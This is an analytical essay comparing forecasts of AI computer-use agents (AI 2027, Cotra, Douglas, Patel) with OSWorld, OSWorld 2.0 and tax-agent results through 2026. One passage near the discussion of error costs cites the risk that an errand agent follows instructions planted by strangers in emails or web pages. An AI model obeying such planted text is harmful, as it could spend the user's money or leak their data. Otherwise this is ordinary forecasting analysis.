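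The OSWorld forecast had looked much worse in mid-July 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reported a best score of 45.2% and suggested that both benchmarks might reach their targets six months after the scenario's publication, instead of three. That guess was accurate for OSWorld, where Agent S3 passed 65% exactly six months after publication. A commenter suspected that OSWorld might saturate at around 70% and then get worse, because its scripts relied on websites that kept changing. XLANG Lab released the repaired version within weeks, and a year later the best score was 90%.

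### OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified?

These dates rest on a disputed comparison. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their forecast before OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the test, existed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) used OSWorld-Verified scores to conclude that computer use was only about a month behind schedule, and a reader objected that this was a different benchmark.

The reader pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about eight points higher on the repaired version of the test than on the original. If the repairs had raised other agents' scores as much, the best score on the original test in early October might have been only about 56%, which would have put progress well behind the forecast. That estimate left out Agent S3's ten-attempt score.

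The post's author replied that the repaired test was not simply easier, since Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%. Operator had been allowed 200 steps for the original score and only 100 for the new one, but the author doubted that this explained the fall, because going from 50 steps to 100 had added just 0.1 points. The reader accepted that the effect varied between agents and withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted.

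The author also argued that people score about 70% on both versions, which would make the two tests equally hard. This argument is weaker because XLANG Lab never retested people on the repaired tasks.

Subtracting Claude's gain of about eight points lowers Agent S3's 69.9% to roughly 62%, just short of the 65% target, while adding back Operator's loss of seven raises it to 77%. The choice of version could therefore move the date agents reached 65% by a month or two, but the forecast still wouldn't be far off. The choice matters even less for the 80% target, because agents had reached 85% by June 2026 and 90% by July.

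### About 65% of the predicted pace

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how fast each measurable prediction in its own AI 2027 scenario was coming true, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

This number depends on how the group combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first to stop these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow", while OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

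A rough version of the same grade for OSWorld divides the time the forecast allowed by the time agents took. The scenario appeared on 3 April 2025, 150 days before the end of August. Agents passed 65% after 183 days, so the pace was

150 ÷ 183 = 82%

of the prediction. If only single attempts count, they may have needed until December, which lowers the pace to about 60%. For the 80% target, the forecast allowed 392 days and agents took 453 at most, a pace of at least 87%. Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026 was an average of single attempts, so the dispute about choosing among ten doesn't affect this second figure. On the whole, computer use kept closer to the scenario's schedule than the group's overall grade would suggest.

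Some of the shortfall was to be expected. In a note added to the web version of *AI 2027* in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, while its median estimates were somewhat later. When a scenario is faster than its authors' median forecast, actual progress should usually be slower than the scenario.

The group also used the grade to adjust the scenario's schedule. The main acceleration runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that everything slows by the same factor, although the group's own results ranged from coding scores that barely moved to revenue that was ahead of schedule. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved its adjusted dates to between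 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Traders in Manifold's market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put the chance of a doubling time under four and a half months at about 70%. The question closes at the end of December.

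This time, early evidence suggests that people underestimated progress in software engineering. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later she wrote that those for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

Even forecasts from the spring now look low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of the 80% time horizon for software, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. For the end of 2026, experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3.

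By November, METR's new tests put the horizon at 50% success at about a working week. In METR's earlier data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, the new 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours, or two to three times what the forecasters expected. The new tests use different tasks, so the result could be closer to the forecast than that. But anyone who lowered their 2026 forecast because SWE-bench in 2025 led them to conclude that people expect too much of coding would probably have made it less accurate.

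## Forecasts that agents would do taxes and run errands

It's easier to check whether an agent has passed 65% on OSWorld than whether agents have become useful assistants, and even people who follow AI closely got the latter wrong. Looking back on 2024, Ajeya Cotra admitted that she had "once again" overestimated how much use people who weren't programmers would get from AI. She had expected an off-the-shelf agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods well enough that she would use it herself. She thought this would arrive at about the same time as AI that could do half-hour coding tasks, and before AI could do ones that take a person more than an hour, but the coding came first.

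Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, had expected AI assistants to take longer. In a scenario from 2021, he had them arriving at the beginning of 2026.

### The "year of AI agents"

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the year might see the first AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Cal Newport reviewed this and similar forecasts in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The head of Salesforce, a software company, had expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concluded that "none of that ended up happening".

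Newport's most memorable example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. One failure proves little, since even the best agents of mid-2025 failed about half of OSWorld's much tidier tasks. His stronger argument is that no agent for other kinds of work matched Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The optimists had expected skill at programming to carry over to other work.

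Altman's statement is hard to score because he wrote "may", gave no threshold for a material change and didn't specify a kind of work. He could reasonably cite programmers, who are part of the workforce, in support of it. Weil's examples were more specific, and they look wrong as forecasts for 2025. Newport also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks language models will never deliver such agents. A bad year for products is weak evidence for Marcus's view, and agents have since done far better on short computer tasks.

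Customers paid much more for AI in 2025 than Cotra expected. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey but underestimated the combined revenue of three leading companies, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30 billion. People usually make the opposite mistakes, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating practical use. Revenue doesn't show what customers used the models for, though, so it isn't evidence that the forecasts about hotel rooms were right.

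### "If someone cares about it"

The best-known forecast about errands comes from a discussion of tax returns in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel's May 2025 interview with the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Douglas said that software agents were about as good as he had expected a year earlier, but that he had expected computer use to be "a little bit better". He called this shortfall a temporary lapse.

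He also predicted that by some point between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. METR's horizons of 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both released before that May, suggest that he was right. Patel then pressed him on computer use:

| Task | By when | Douglas's answer |
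|---|---|---|
| Apply three effects in Photoshop to a particular photo | May 2026 | "Totally" |
| Book flights | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" |
| Click through TurboTax, a program for filing taxes | May 2026 | "I think yes" |
| Do Patel's taxes "with a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | No |
| Fill out company expense reports reliably | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" |
| Notice what it is unsure about and ask | End of 2026 | Yes, though doing so all the time would be "somewhat tricky" |
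| Do the whole tax return, including searching an inbox and deciding what counts as a business expense | End of 2026 | "If someone cares about it" |

Patel had objected to an earlier version of the last answer, saying "That's not a real prediction." Bricken disagreed. He thought the task wasn't very hard, but someone had to connect the agent to all the accounts it needed, and few people would bother for a chore they do once a year. Douglas thought one person could solve the task in a month.

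Patel (2025) left out the condition in an essay the next month. He wrote that the two researchers expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI "Go do my taxes." The AI would search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, compile the receipts, pick out the business expenses, ask about unclear cases and submit Form 1040, the main US income tax return. Douglas had agreed to parts of this, but the expense report was the only errand he predicted for the end of 2026 without a condition.

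Patel's own forecast was for a harder job. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts on different websites and emailing people who owed him invoices. He thought computer use was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, and noted that GPT-4 came four years later. Four years from June 2025 would be 2029, so his date is slightly earlier than the comparison implies. Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, expected a roughly equivalent milestone in early 2028.

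Douglas and Patel could both be right. An agent might handle an employee's tax return in 2026 because a company had trained it to, but still be unable to run a week-long project for a small business until 2028.

### Tax returns in 2026

Filing a tax return involves collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software and calculating the result. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested only the calculation and found that the leading models of mid-2025 couldn't do it reliably. Agents don't have to do the calculation themselves, though, because ordinary tax software already does it. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* describes a product in which one agent gathers the documents, another prepares the return and a conventional program does every calculation.

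In *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*, Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of an agent preparing tax returns. They work at OpenAI and Thrive Holdings, which owns and operates businesses in several industries. Their system, Tax AI, processed 7,000 returns in a pilot at accounting firms during the 2026 tax season. An accountant uploads a client's files and notes, and Tax AI extracts the figures and drafts an entry for the tax software. The accountant then corrects and approves the draft.

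The developers report that Tax AI saves about a third of preparation time and increases the number of returns completed by about half. These are nearly the same finding, since someone who needs two thirds of the time per return can do

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as many. They also report accuracy of "up to 97%", which is a maximum. At launch, only a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields filled in correctly. Within six weeks 86% did, which still left about one return in seven below that level. A draft like that may save an accountant some typing, but nobody should file it.

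Tax AI improved because its developers recorded every correction, keeping the value it had proposed for each field, the accountant's change and the value in the filed return. When accountants kept making the same correction, the team turned those cases into a test, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed changes to the program for engineers to review. For rental income alone, it took about six weeks and a lot of oversight to reach 90% precision (the share of entered values that were right) and 90% recall (the share of required values that it found). The whole project took six months, and people still supplied the documents and approved the filings. Douglas's estimate of one person-month for the entire errand looks much too low.

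By the autumn, several companies were selling agents for tax work. Gaetano (2026), in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*, describes one that supposedly does nearly all the preparation of a Form 1040, including parts that depend on context. TaxGPT's agent works through a web browser, so it is closer to the kind of computer use Patel had in mind. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent*, a second agent then compares the return with the source documents and flags sensitive items for an accountant.

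In October the software company Wolters Kluwer added agents to two of its tax programs. Bramwell (2026), in *Wolters Kluwer Adds Agentic Tax Preparation to TaxWise*, describes one as automating routine work, while O'Bannon (2026), in *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation*, describes the other as giving professionals a better starting point for their review. Wolters Kluwer has an incentive to overstate what its products can do, so it is telling that it mostly sells these agents as help for a professional who checks the result.

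The news site PYMNTS tested Perplexity Computer, a general-purpose agent, on a real tax return. The testers uploaded a W-2, the form US employers use to report wages, and entered the types of income. The agent completed the federal form in about 20 steps, even though the testers declined to give a Social Security number. The final balance was $66 lower than on a version prepared by a person. Either version could have been wrong, and one return can't show how often the agent makes mistakes.

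Chatbots were unreliable at tax work. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports that they misread digits on tax documents and, in a study at Loyola University Chicago, got a simple tax question wrong two thirds of the time. Even so, 26% of US workers in one survey planned to use AI to help file their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier.

Agents in late 2026 can therefore draft much of a return once someone has gathered the documents. Nobody appears to have shown one reliably doing Patel's whole errand, from searching the inbox to filing with the tax office. *TaxBench*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, comes close to covering it and will check whether agents ask for missing information, but it was still in development in July. The deadline is also a few weeks away, and most Americans won't file their next return until early 2027.

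Douglas's condition makes his forecast even harder to score. OpenAI evidently cared about taxes, since it assigned engineers and researchers to work on them. But Douglas had specified training a model to interpret the tax code, and the Tax AI team describes improving the software around the model instead. On a strict reading, his forecast about tax returns remains untested.

His unconditional forecast about expense reports looks doubtful. In the first tests of OSWorld 2.0, which includes an expense claim, the best agent finished only about a fifth of the tasks. But that score covers many other kinds of work, so it doesn't show how often agents can complete expense reports. The Photoshop forecast is easier to believe, because OSWorld's short tasks include similar edits in GIMP.

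### Too little data

Patel, who acknowledged that he wasn't an AI researcher, gave several reasons to doubt the tax forecast, including a shortage of data. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text on the internet, but there was no comparable record of people using computers. He quoted a comparison by the company Mechanize, which said that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power.

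He anticipated the reply that training on text may already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work. Douglas had made a similar point in the interview, saying that the learning curves of agents from around 2017 stayed "flat, flat, flat" at first, whereas a language model already knows enough to succeed sometimes. A model like GPT-4, which completed 12% of OSWorld's tasks in 2024, would produce some successes from the start of training.

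For short tasks, the evidence favours this reply. The best OSWorld score rose from 38% to 85% between January 2025 and June 2026, even though no public collection of recordings on the scale of the internet's text had appeared. Companies may have bought or made large private collections, so the data shortage could have been real but fixable with money, as when DeepMind paid for 6,300 hours of demonstrations.

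### Two hours before any feedback

Patel also argued that longer tasks slow down training. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes two minutes to solve a maths problem. One copy working around the clock could attempt 720 problems a day, but only 12 two-hour errands. If it succeeded at one errand in ten, it would get about one success a day to learn from.

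Developers can run many copies at once and give feedback along the way. Bricken compared this feedback to homework that breaks a hard problem into ten smaller questions. Douglas described a trade-off between paying people to design such intermediate steps and paying for enough computing power to do without them. He thought computer use was only "slightly harder" than maths or coding to fit into a feedback loop.

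By November 2026, models could finish some software tasks that take a person about a week, which suggests that length alone isn't the problem. Programmers have many ways to check unfinished work, such as running the code or testing one part of it, but a half-finished tax return doesn't show that the champagne on a hotel bill was a personal expense. The Tax AI team got its feedback from accountants who knew the right answer and corrected the drafts. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for tasks that are hard to check than for tasks that are merely long.

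### The cost of screenshots

Patel said in the interview that he expected images to make computer use expensive. Douglas replied that it was "not that bad" and that images didn't take up that much.

An example shows how both could be right. Suppose each screenshot takes up 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes its input. Over 30 steps, the agent takes 30,000 tokens' worth of screenshots. If it sends the model every earlier screenshot again at each step, the model has to process

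1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens.

For a task of 300 steps, the total is about 45 million, so taking ten times as many steps raises the total almost a hundredfold. Developers can avoid most of this increase by discarding old screenshots or reusing earlier processing, although an agent that discards a screenshot may lose something it needs later.

By late 2025 the cost no longer looked prohibitive for short tasks. One attempt by Agent S3 cost 72 cents on a task that typically took a student about two minutes, which is equivalent to paying a person about $22 an hour. That is too expensive for many errands, but AI companies could easily afford it while training a model.

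### Slow methods and practice software

Patel's last reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get right. Training reasoning models on maths and coding problems with answers that a computer can check seems simple in hindsight, but by his count OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first such model (the first preview of o1 came after 18 months). He expected computer use to be harder. He gave the same answer to the suggestion that models could write millions of practice programs for themselves and learn by using them.

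*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a whole supply chain of companies that build training environments, in which a model practises navigating a browser or building financial models in Excel and receives a score. This weakens Patel's June argument, because the industry was already supplying some of the practice and feedback he had said was missing.

He nonetheless took it as a bad sign. People don't need a special training phase for every program they use, so a model that does need one still can't learn the way a person can. He gave the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that nobody would build one training program for the way her lab prepares slides and then another for her next small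 task.

This objection applies less to tax returns than to most errands. Millions of Americans fill out the same form, so a company can spread the cost of training over all of them. Patel also accepted that it makes sense to train models on common tools such as browsers. Finding a small business's missing invoices is more like the biologist's work with slides, because each firm has its own suppliers, websites and habits.

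Douglas thought the lag was mostly due to priorities. AI companies had too few people, and coding was more valuable than computer use and easier to make progress on. Researchers also preferred to work on abilities they admired in themselves. They respected a model that could beat them at the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, but didn't much care whether it was better than them at Excel.

The quick rise in OSWorld scores once companies began training for computer use fits this explanation. But in hindsight, almost any lag can be blamed on a lack of interest. If the explanation is right, forecasters would also have to predict what a handful of companies will choose to work on, which is difficult.

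### The cost of a mistake

A capable agent may still be a poor choice for an errand. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed why some agents had become useful sooner than others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, pointed to the consequences of errors. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, more useful than a shopping agent because it doesn't take real-world actions with serious consequences.

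We can estimate how reliable an errand agent has to be. If a success saves *s* minutes and a mistake costs *m* minutes, the agent saves time on average only if its error rate is below

*s* ÷ (*s* + *m*).

Suppose a correct flight booking saves 15 minutes and a wrong one takes five hours to sort out. An agent then saves time overall only if it gets fewer than 15 ÷ 315 = 4.8% of bookings wrong. If a good report also saves 15 minutes but a bad one wastes only 10 minutes of reading, an agent that writes reports can fail almost 60% of the time and still be worth using. These figures are invented, but they show why an agent that completes 86% of OSWorld's tasks might still not be worth using to book flights.

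Narayanan argued that this also slows development, because agents have to encounter unusual cases in real use to learn from them, and customers may not want to discover the failures themselves. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might carry over to real errands. He agreed that such transfer would count strongly against his view. She also asked about an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but only slowly and at high cost because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said he would find that "super convincing", but had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable enough.

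Security is another reason to hold back a product. Willison (2025), a software developer who had tested many AI tools, wrote in January that language models are "inherently gullible". An errand agent may have access to the user's bank card while it reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and it might follow instructions that strangers have addressed to it there.

Both explanations help explain why useful errand agents could arrive later than benchmark scores suggest. They don't account for the low scores themselves, because an agent on a virtual machine can't waste anyone's money. Cotra's forecast of a booking agent depended on both the model's ability and a company's willingness to release it.

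### A modern Moravec's paradox

This lag resembles a much older puzzle in AI, known as Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. In 1966, for instance, ten years after computers began proving theorems in logic, researchers at MIT gave undergraduates a summer project to write a program that could describe the objects in a picture. Programs didn't become good at describing images until the 2010s.

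The usual explanation is that natural selection has had far longer to refine seeing and moving, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years, than abstract reasoning, which is at most about two million years old. People see and move without conscious effort, so it is hard to work out how they do it. A task that feels easy to a person may therefore be very complicated.

In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su, who leads research on computer-use agents at Ohio State University, argues that the paradox has returned in a modern form. Su contrasts the gold-medal results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad with agents that were slow, expensive and unreliable at ordinary computer work. Su estimates that many uses would need a success rate of at least 95%, but agents were then scoring 30% to 60% on benchmarks made up mostly of simple tasks.

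The evolutionary explanation doesn't carry over very well. Nobody evolved to use a checkout page, and graphical interfaces are only a few decades old. Vision is part of the problem, but GPT-4 also did badly on WebArena, where it received a text description of each page. Su's more specific reasons are more convincing:

- Mathematics and code follow formal rules, but every website has its own. What one program calls an "issue" is a "ticket" in another and a "card" in a third. Some shops make customers log in before they pay, while others let them create an account afterwards.
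- People rely on preferences that they never write down. Someone ordering groceries knows which brands they like and when to buy the cheap version. Having to spell all this out for an agent would defeat the purpose of using one.
- Much of the knowledge needed for office work is undocumented, such as how a particular company handles reimbursements or who has to approve a purchase.

These reasons apply more to errands than to OSWorld, whose instructions are supposed to contain everything the agent needs. Su warned that agents might fall short of real autonomy for years, and doubted that models trained in practice environments would cope with very different real sites. On short benchmark tasks, agents improved much faster than that warning might suggest, passing 85% on OSWorld within about a year, compared with a wait of almost fifty years for the 1966 vision project. But Su could still be right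 about errands, because an agent can score well on OSWorld without knowing which brands the user prefers or what the company's approval rules are.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra made another set of forecasts, this time with separate tasks for errands and mathematics. She chose five areas and named two tasks in each. She gave the easier one about an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, and the harder one about 20%. She also allowed the AI a budget similar to what a person would charge for the same work. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten as of 13 August:

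| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Status | Harder task (about 20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Playing video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not yet |
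| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a game she admires | Not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was "clearly well ahead" of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the olympiad in July. Agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. It was still unclear whether the harder forecast had come true, because some people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper.

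If the mathematics paper counts as done, her 20% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, a large error, because she expected too little of AI. If no AI can organise the birthday party by the end of December, her 80% forecast also scores 0.64, but because she expected too much. If both happen, she would have made almost the same mistake as when she expected a booking agent before hour-long coding tasks.

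The party is hard to judge because each part of it seems within reach. An agent can write invitations, track replies and order a cake, but Cotra noted that "we're not seeing it in action". She asked two AI models to help with the scoring. The answer from Anthropic's Fable was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. OpenAI's Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra found this more plausible. She also suggested that an agent might be able to organize the party, but only with more setup and expense than most people would accept for a child's party.

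She was much more confident about the wedding. People have a strong financial incentive to automate wedding planning, and she thought she would certainly have heard about the first wedding an AI planned from start to finish. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgment to be a serious problem in a project that large, which involves negotiating with caterers and photographers and changing the seating plan as guests reply.

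The lack of news is better evidence about whether agents can plan weddings than about whether they can plan parties. Few parents would spend days setting up an agent to order a piñata, so even a capable agent might go unused. Couples often pay a planner thousands of dollars, so there is a strong financial incentive to get an agent to do the planner's job.

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The mathematics tasks are the easiest to specify, while the wedding task is harder because it depends on what a particular couple wants, and they may not know until they have seen a few venues.

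## OSWorld 2.0 and tasks that take a person hours

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when agents had nearly saturated its older set of two-minute tasks. The new test has 108 longer jobs, such as filing an expense claim, and agents scored far lower on them. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, finished only 20.6% of the new jobs. By September a newer Claude model finished 41.7%, but the test had changed by then.

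### Websites, messages and a simulated user

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median task in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (requests to the computer, such as a click or a command) per job, compared with about 30 before. The number also depends on the agent, since GPT-5.5 made only about 150. Roughly two thirds of the jobs require more than one application or website. They include filling in purchase orders, applying for a visa and rebuilding a bracket in 3D design software from an engineering drawing.

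The lab built 31 websites for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so it could control what the agent found there. In ten of the jobs, messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In six, some information is missing or wrong and the agent should ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the lab supplied for that job.

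The human times, including the 1.6-hour figure, are rough estimates. Two annotators each chose a time range for every job, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other chose 2 to 5 hours, the job would count as about 65 minutes, or √(20 × 210). Few of the jobs came from interviews with professionals. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning the software from tutorials and documentation, so most are careful imitations of professional work.

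### An expense claim in 493 steps

The user has attended the AI conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim for registration, flights and hotels. The user explains that the receipts are in the email inbox, the charges are in the bank account, and an earlier claim contains the necessary personal details. The reimbursement policy is already open on the screen.

In one run, the agent started with the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example). It then worked through the inbox. The receipt for a four-night stay in Menlo Park shows several amounts:

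4 × $461.50 + $260.61 + $247.38 = $2,353.99,

and the agent had to pick out the total. At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. By step 249 it was comparing two flights and two stays with the bank's records. At step 274 it wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents. It filled in five lines of expenses, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

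Most of this was right, but the agent got the location wrong for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. An accounts department would probably send the claim back, although correcting it would take a person much less time than starting again. The run scored 0.76 out of 1 on one of the benchmark's measures and 0 on the other.

### Strict and partial scores

Each job has a list of checkpoints, 27.25 on average, with different weights. After the agent stops, scripts check the final state of the files and websites. A language model judges what a script can't, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

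For job *i*, let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight of checkpoint *j*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent passed that checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. Then

partial score = average over all jobs of Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ,

strict score = average over all jobs of Πⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ.

The product is 1 only if the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent that finishes half the jobs perfectly and makes no progress on the rest has partial and strict scores of 50%. An agent that completes 90% of every job has a partial score of 90% and a strict score of zero.

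People would also fail many tasks under the strict score. Someone who got each checkpoint right 98% of the time (an invented figure), with independent mistakes, would finish only 0.98²⁷ = 58% of jobs with 27 checkpoints. Readers could compare an agent's score on the original OSWorld with the students' 72%, but they can't use the 1.6 hours this way because it is a time, not a success rate.

Partial scores can easily mislead. Steel.dev ranks agents on OSWorld 2.0 by partial score, and Simular's agent Sai is second with 73.0%. But Sai's strict score is 28.25%, which means it finished about 30 of the 108 jobs. A partial score near the old human baseline therefore doesn't show that Sai does hours of office work about as well as a person. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score, 66.9%, but a higher strict score, 32.0%. Which of the two is better depends on whether the user wants a finished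 job or a draft to correct.

Sai looks cheaper than Opus 4.8. Simular, which helped develop the benchmark and ran this test itself, reports that Sai cost $15.70 per job, or $56 for each job finished. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per job in June, which works out to $351 for each job finished. In practice, the user would also have to pay someone to check which jobs were finished.

### Did length cause the low scores?

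The researchers sorted the jobs by how long they take a person. These were the strict scores in June, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Time a person needs | Number of jobs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
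| 163 minutes to 6 hours | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents clearly did worse on longer jobs, but the zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that could finish 10% of such jobs would still have a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of finishing none of these 17. All three models finished none, but they may have failed for the same reasons, so three zeros may not be much stronger evidence than one.

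The first row is weak evidence that length wasn't the only problem. The leading agents passed about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, which typically take a person two minutes. If only length mattered, such an agent would finish about 31% of 25-minute jobs, according to METR's formula with its usual slope of 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 24% and 20% of the jobs under 45 minutes. There were only 25 of these jobs, so chance alone could explain the difference.

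A higher step limit helped some agents and not others. Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, publishes a leaderboard with results at three limits. Opus 4.7 finished 4.6% of the jobs within 150 steps, 13.0% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 finished 13% at every limit.

### From 20.6% to 41.7%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the model a strict score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%, averaged over five runs. The strict score is twice Opus 4.8's from June, but the two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark. XLANG Lab released revised tasks in August and then corrected some of them. Anthropic used the corrected tasks, added its own fixes to their setup and grading, and reported those fixes to the lab. It warned readers not to compare the results directly with earlier ones.

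Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of how much the changes mattered. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 70.6% from Anthropic's earlier test of the model, and Anthropic measured 75.4% when it repeated the test under the new conditions. The older Claude Fable 5 rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. The changes therefore seem to have added five to seven points to the partial scores. The strict scores for Opus 5 vary even more:

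| System | Strict score | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, modified August tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified August tasks |

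Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort that differ by 13 points, and it doesn't explain why. It may have revised the tasks. Even the lower strict score is 11 points above Opus 4.8's, so the models did improve. But the 13-point difference is more than twice Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5, which was less than six points when Anthropic tested both under the same conditions.

The test did need repairs. In one visa application, Opus 4.7 did what the user wanted but lost points because of a fault in the checking script. When the researchers had the June runs labelled by type of problem, about 40% of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or the scripts recorded. But a company has more reason to look for checks that wrongly fail its model than for checks that wrongly pass it. Independent results on the final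 tasks would settle how much of the gain is real, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that XLANG Lab hadn't updated its official results since 25 June.

Fable 5.1 may also be somewhat better than its score. Anthropic ran it with its usual safeguards, which block some requests about hacking and biology, and gave a task a score of zero if they intervened. Fable 5.1's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November, but neither appeared in Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 results in early December.

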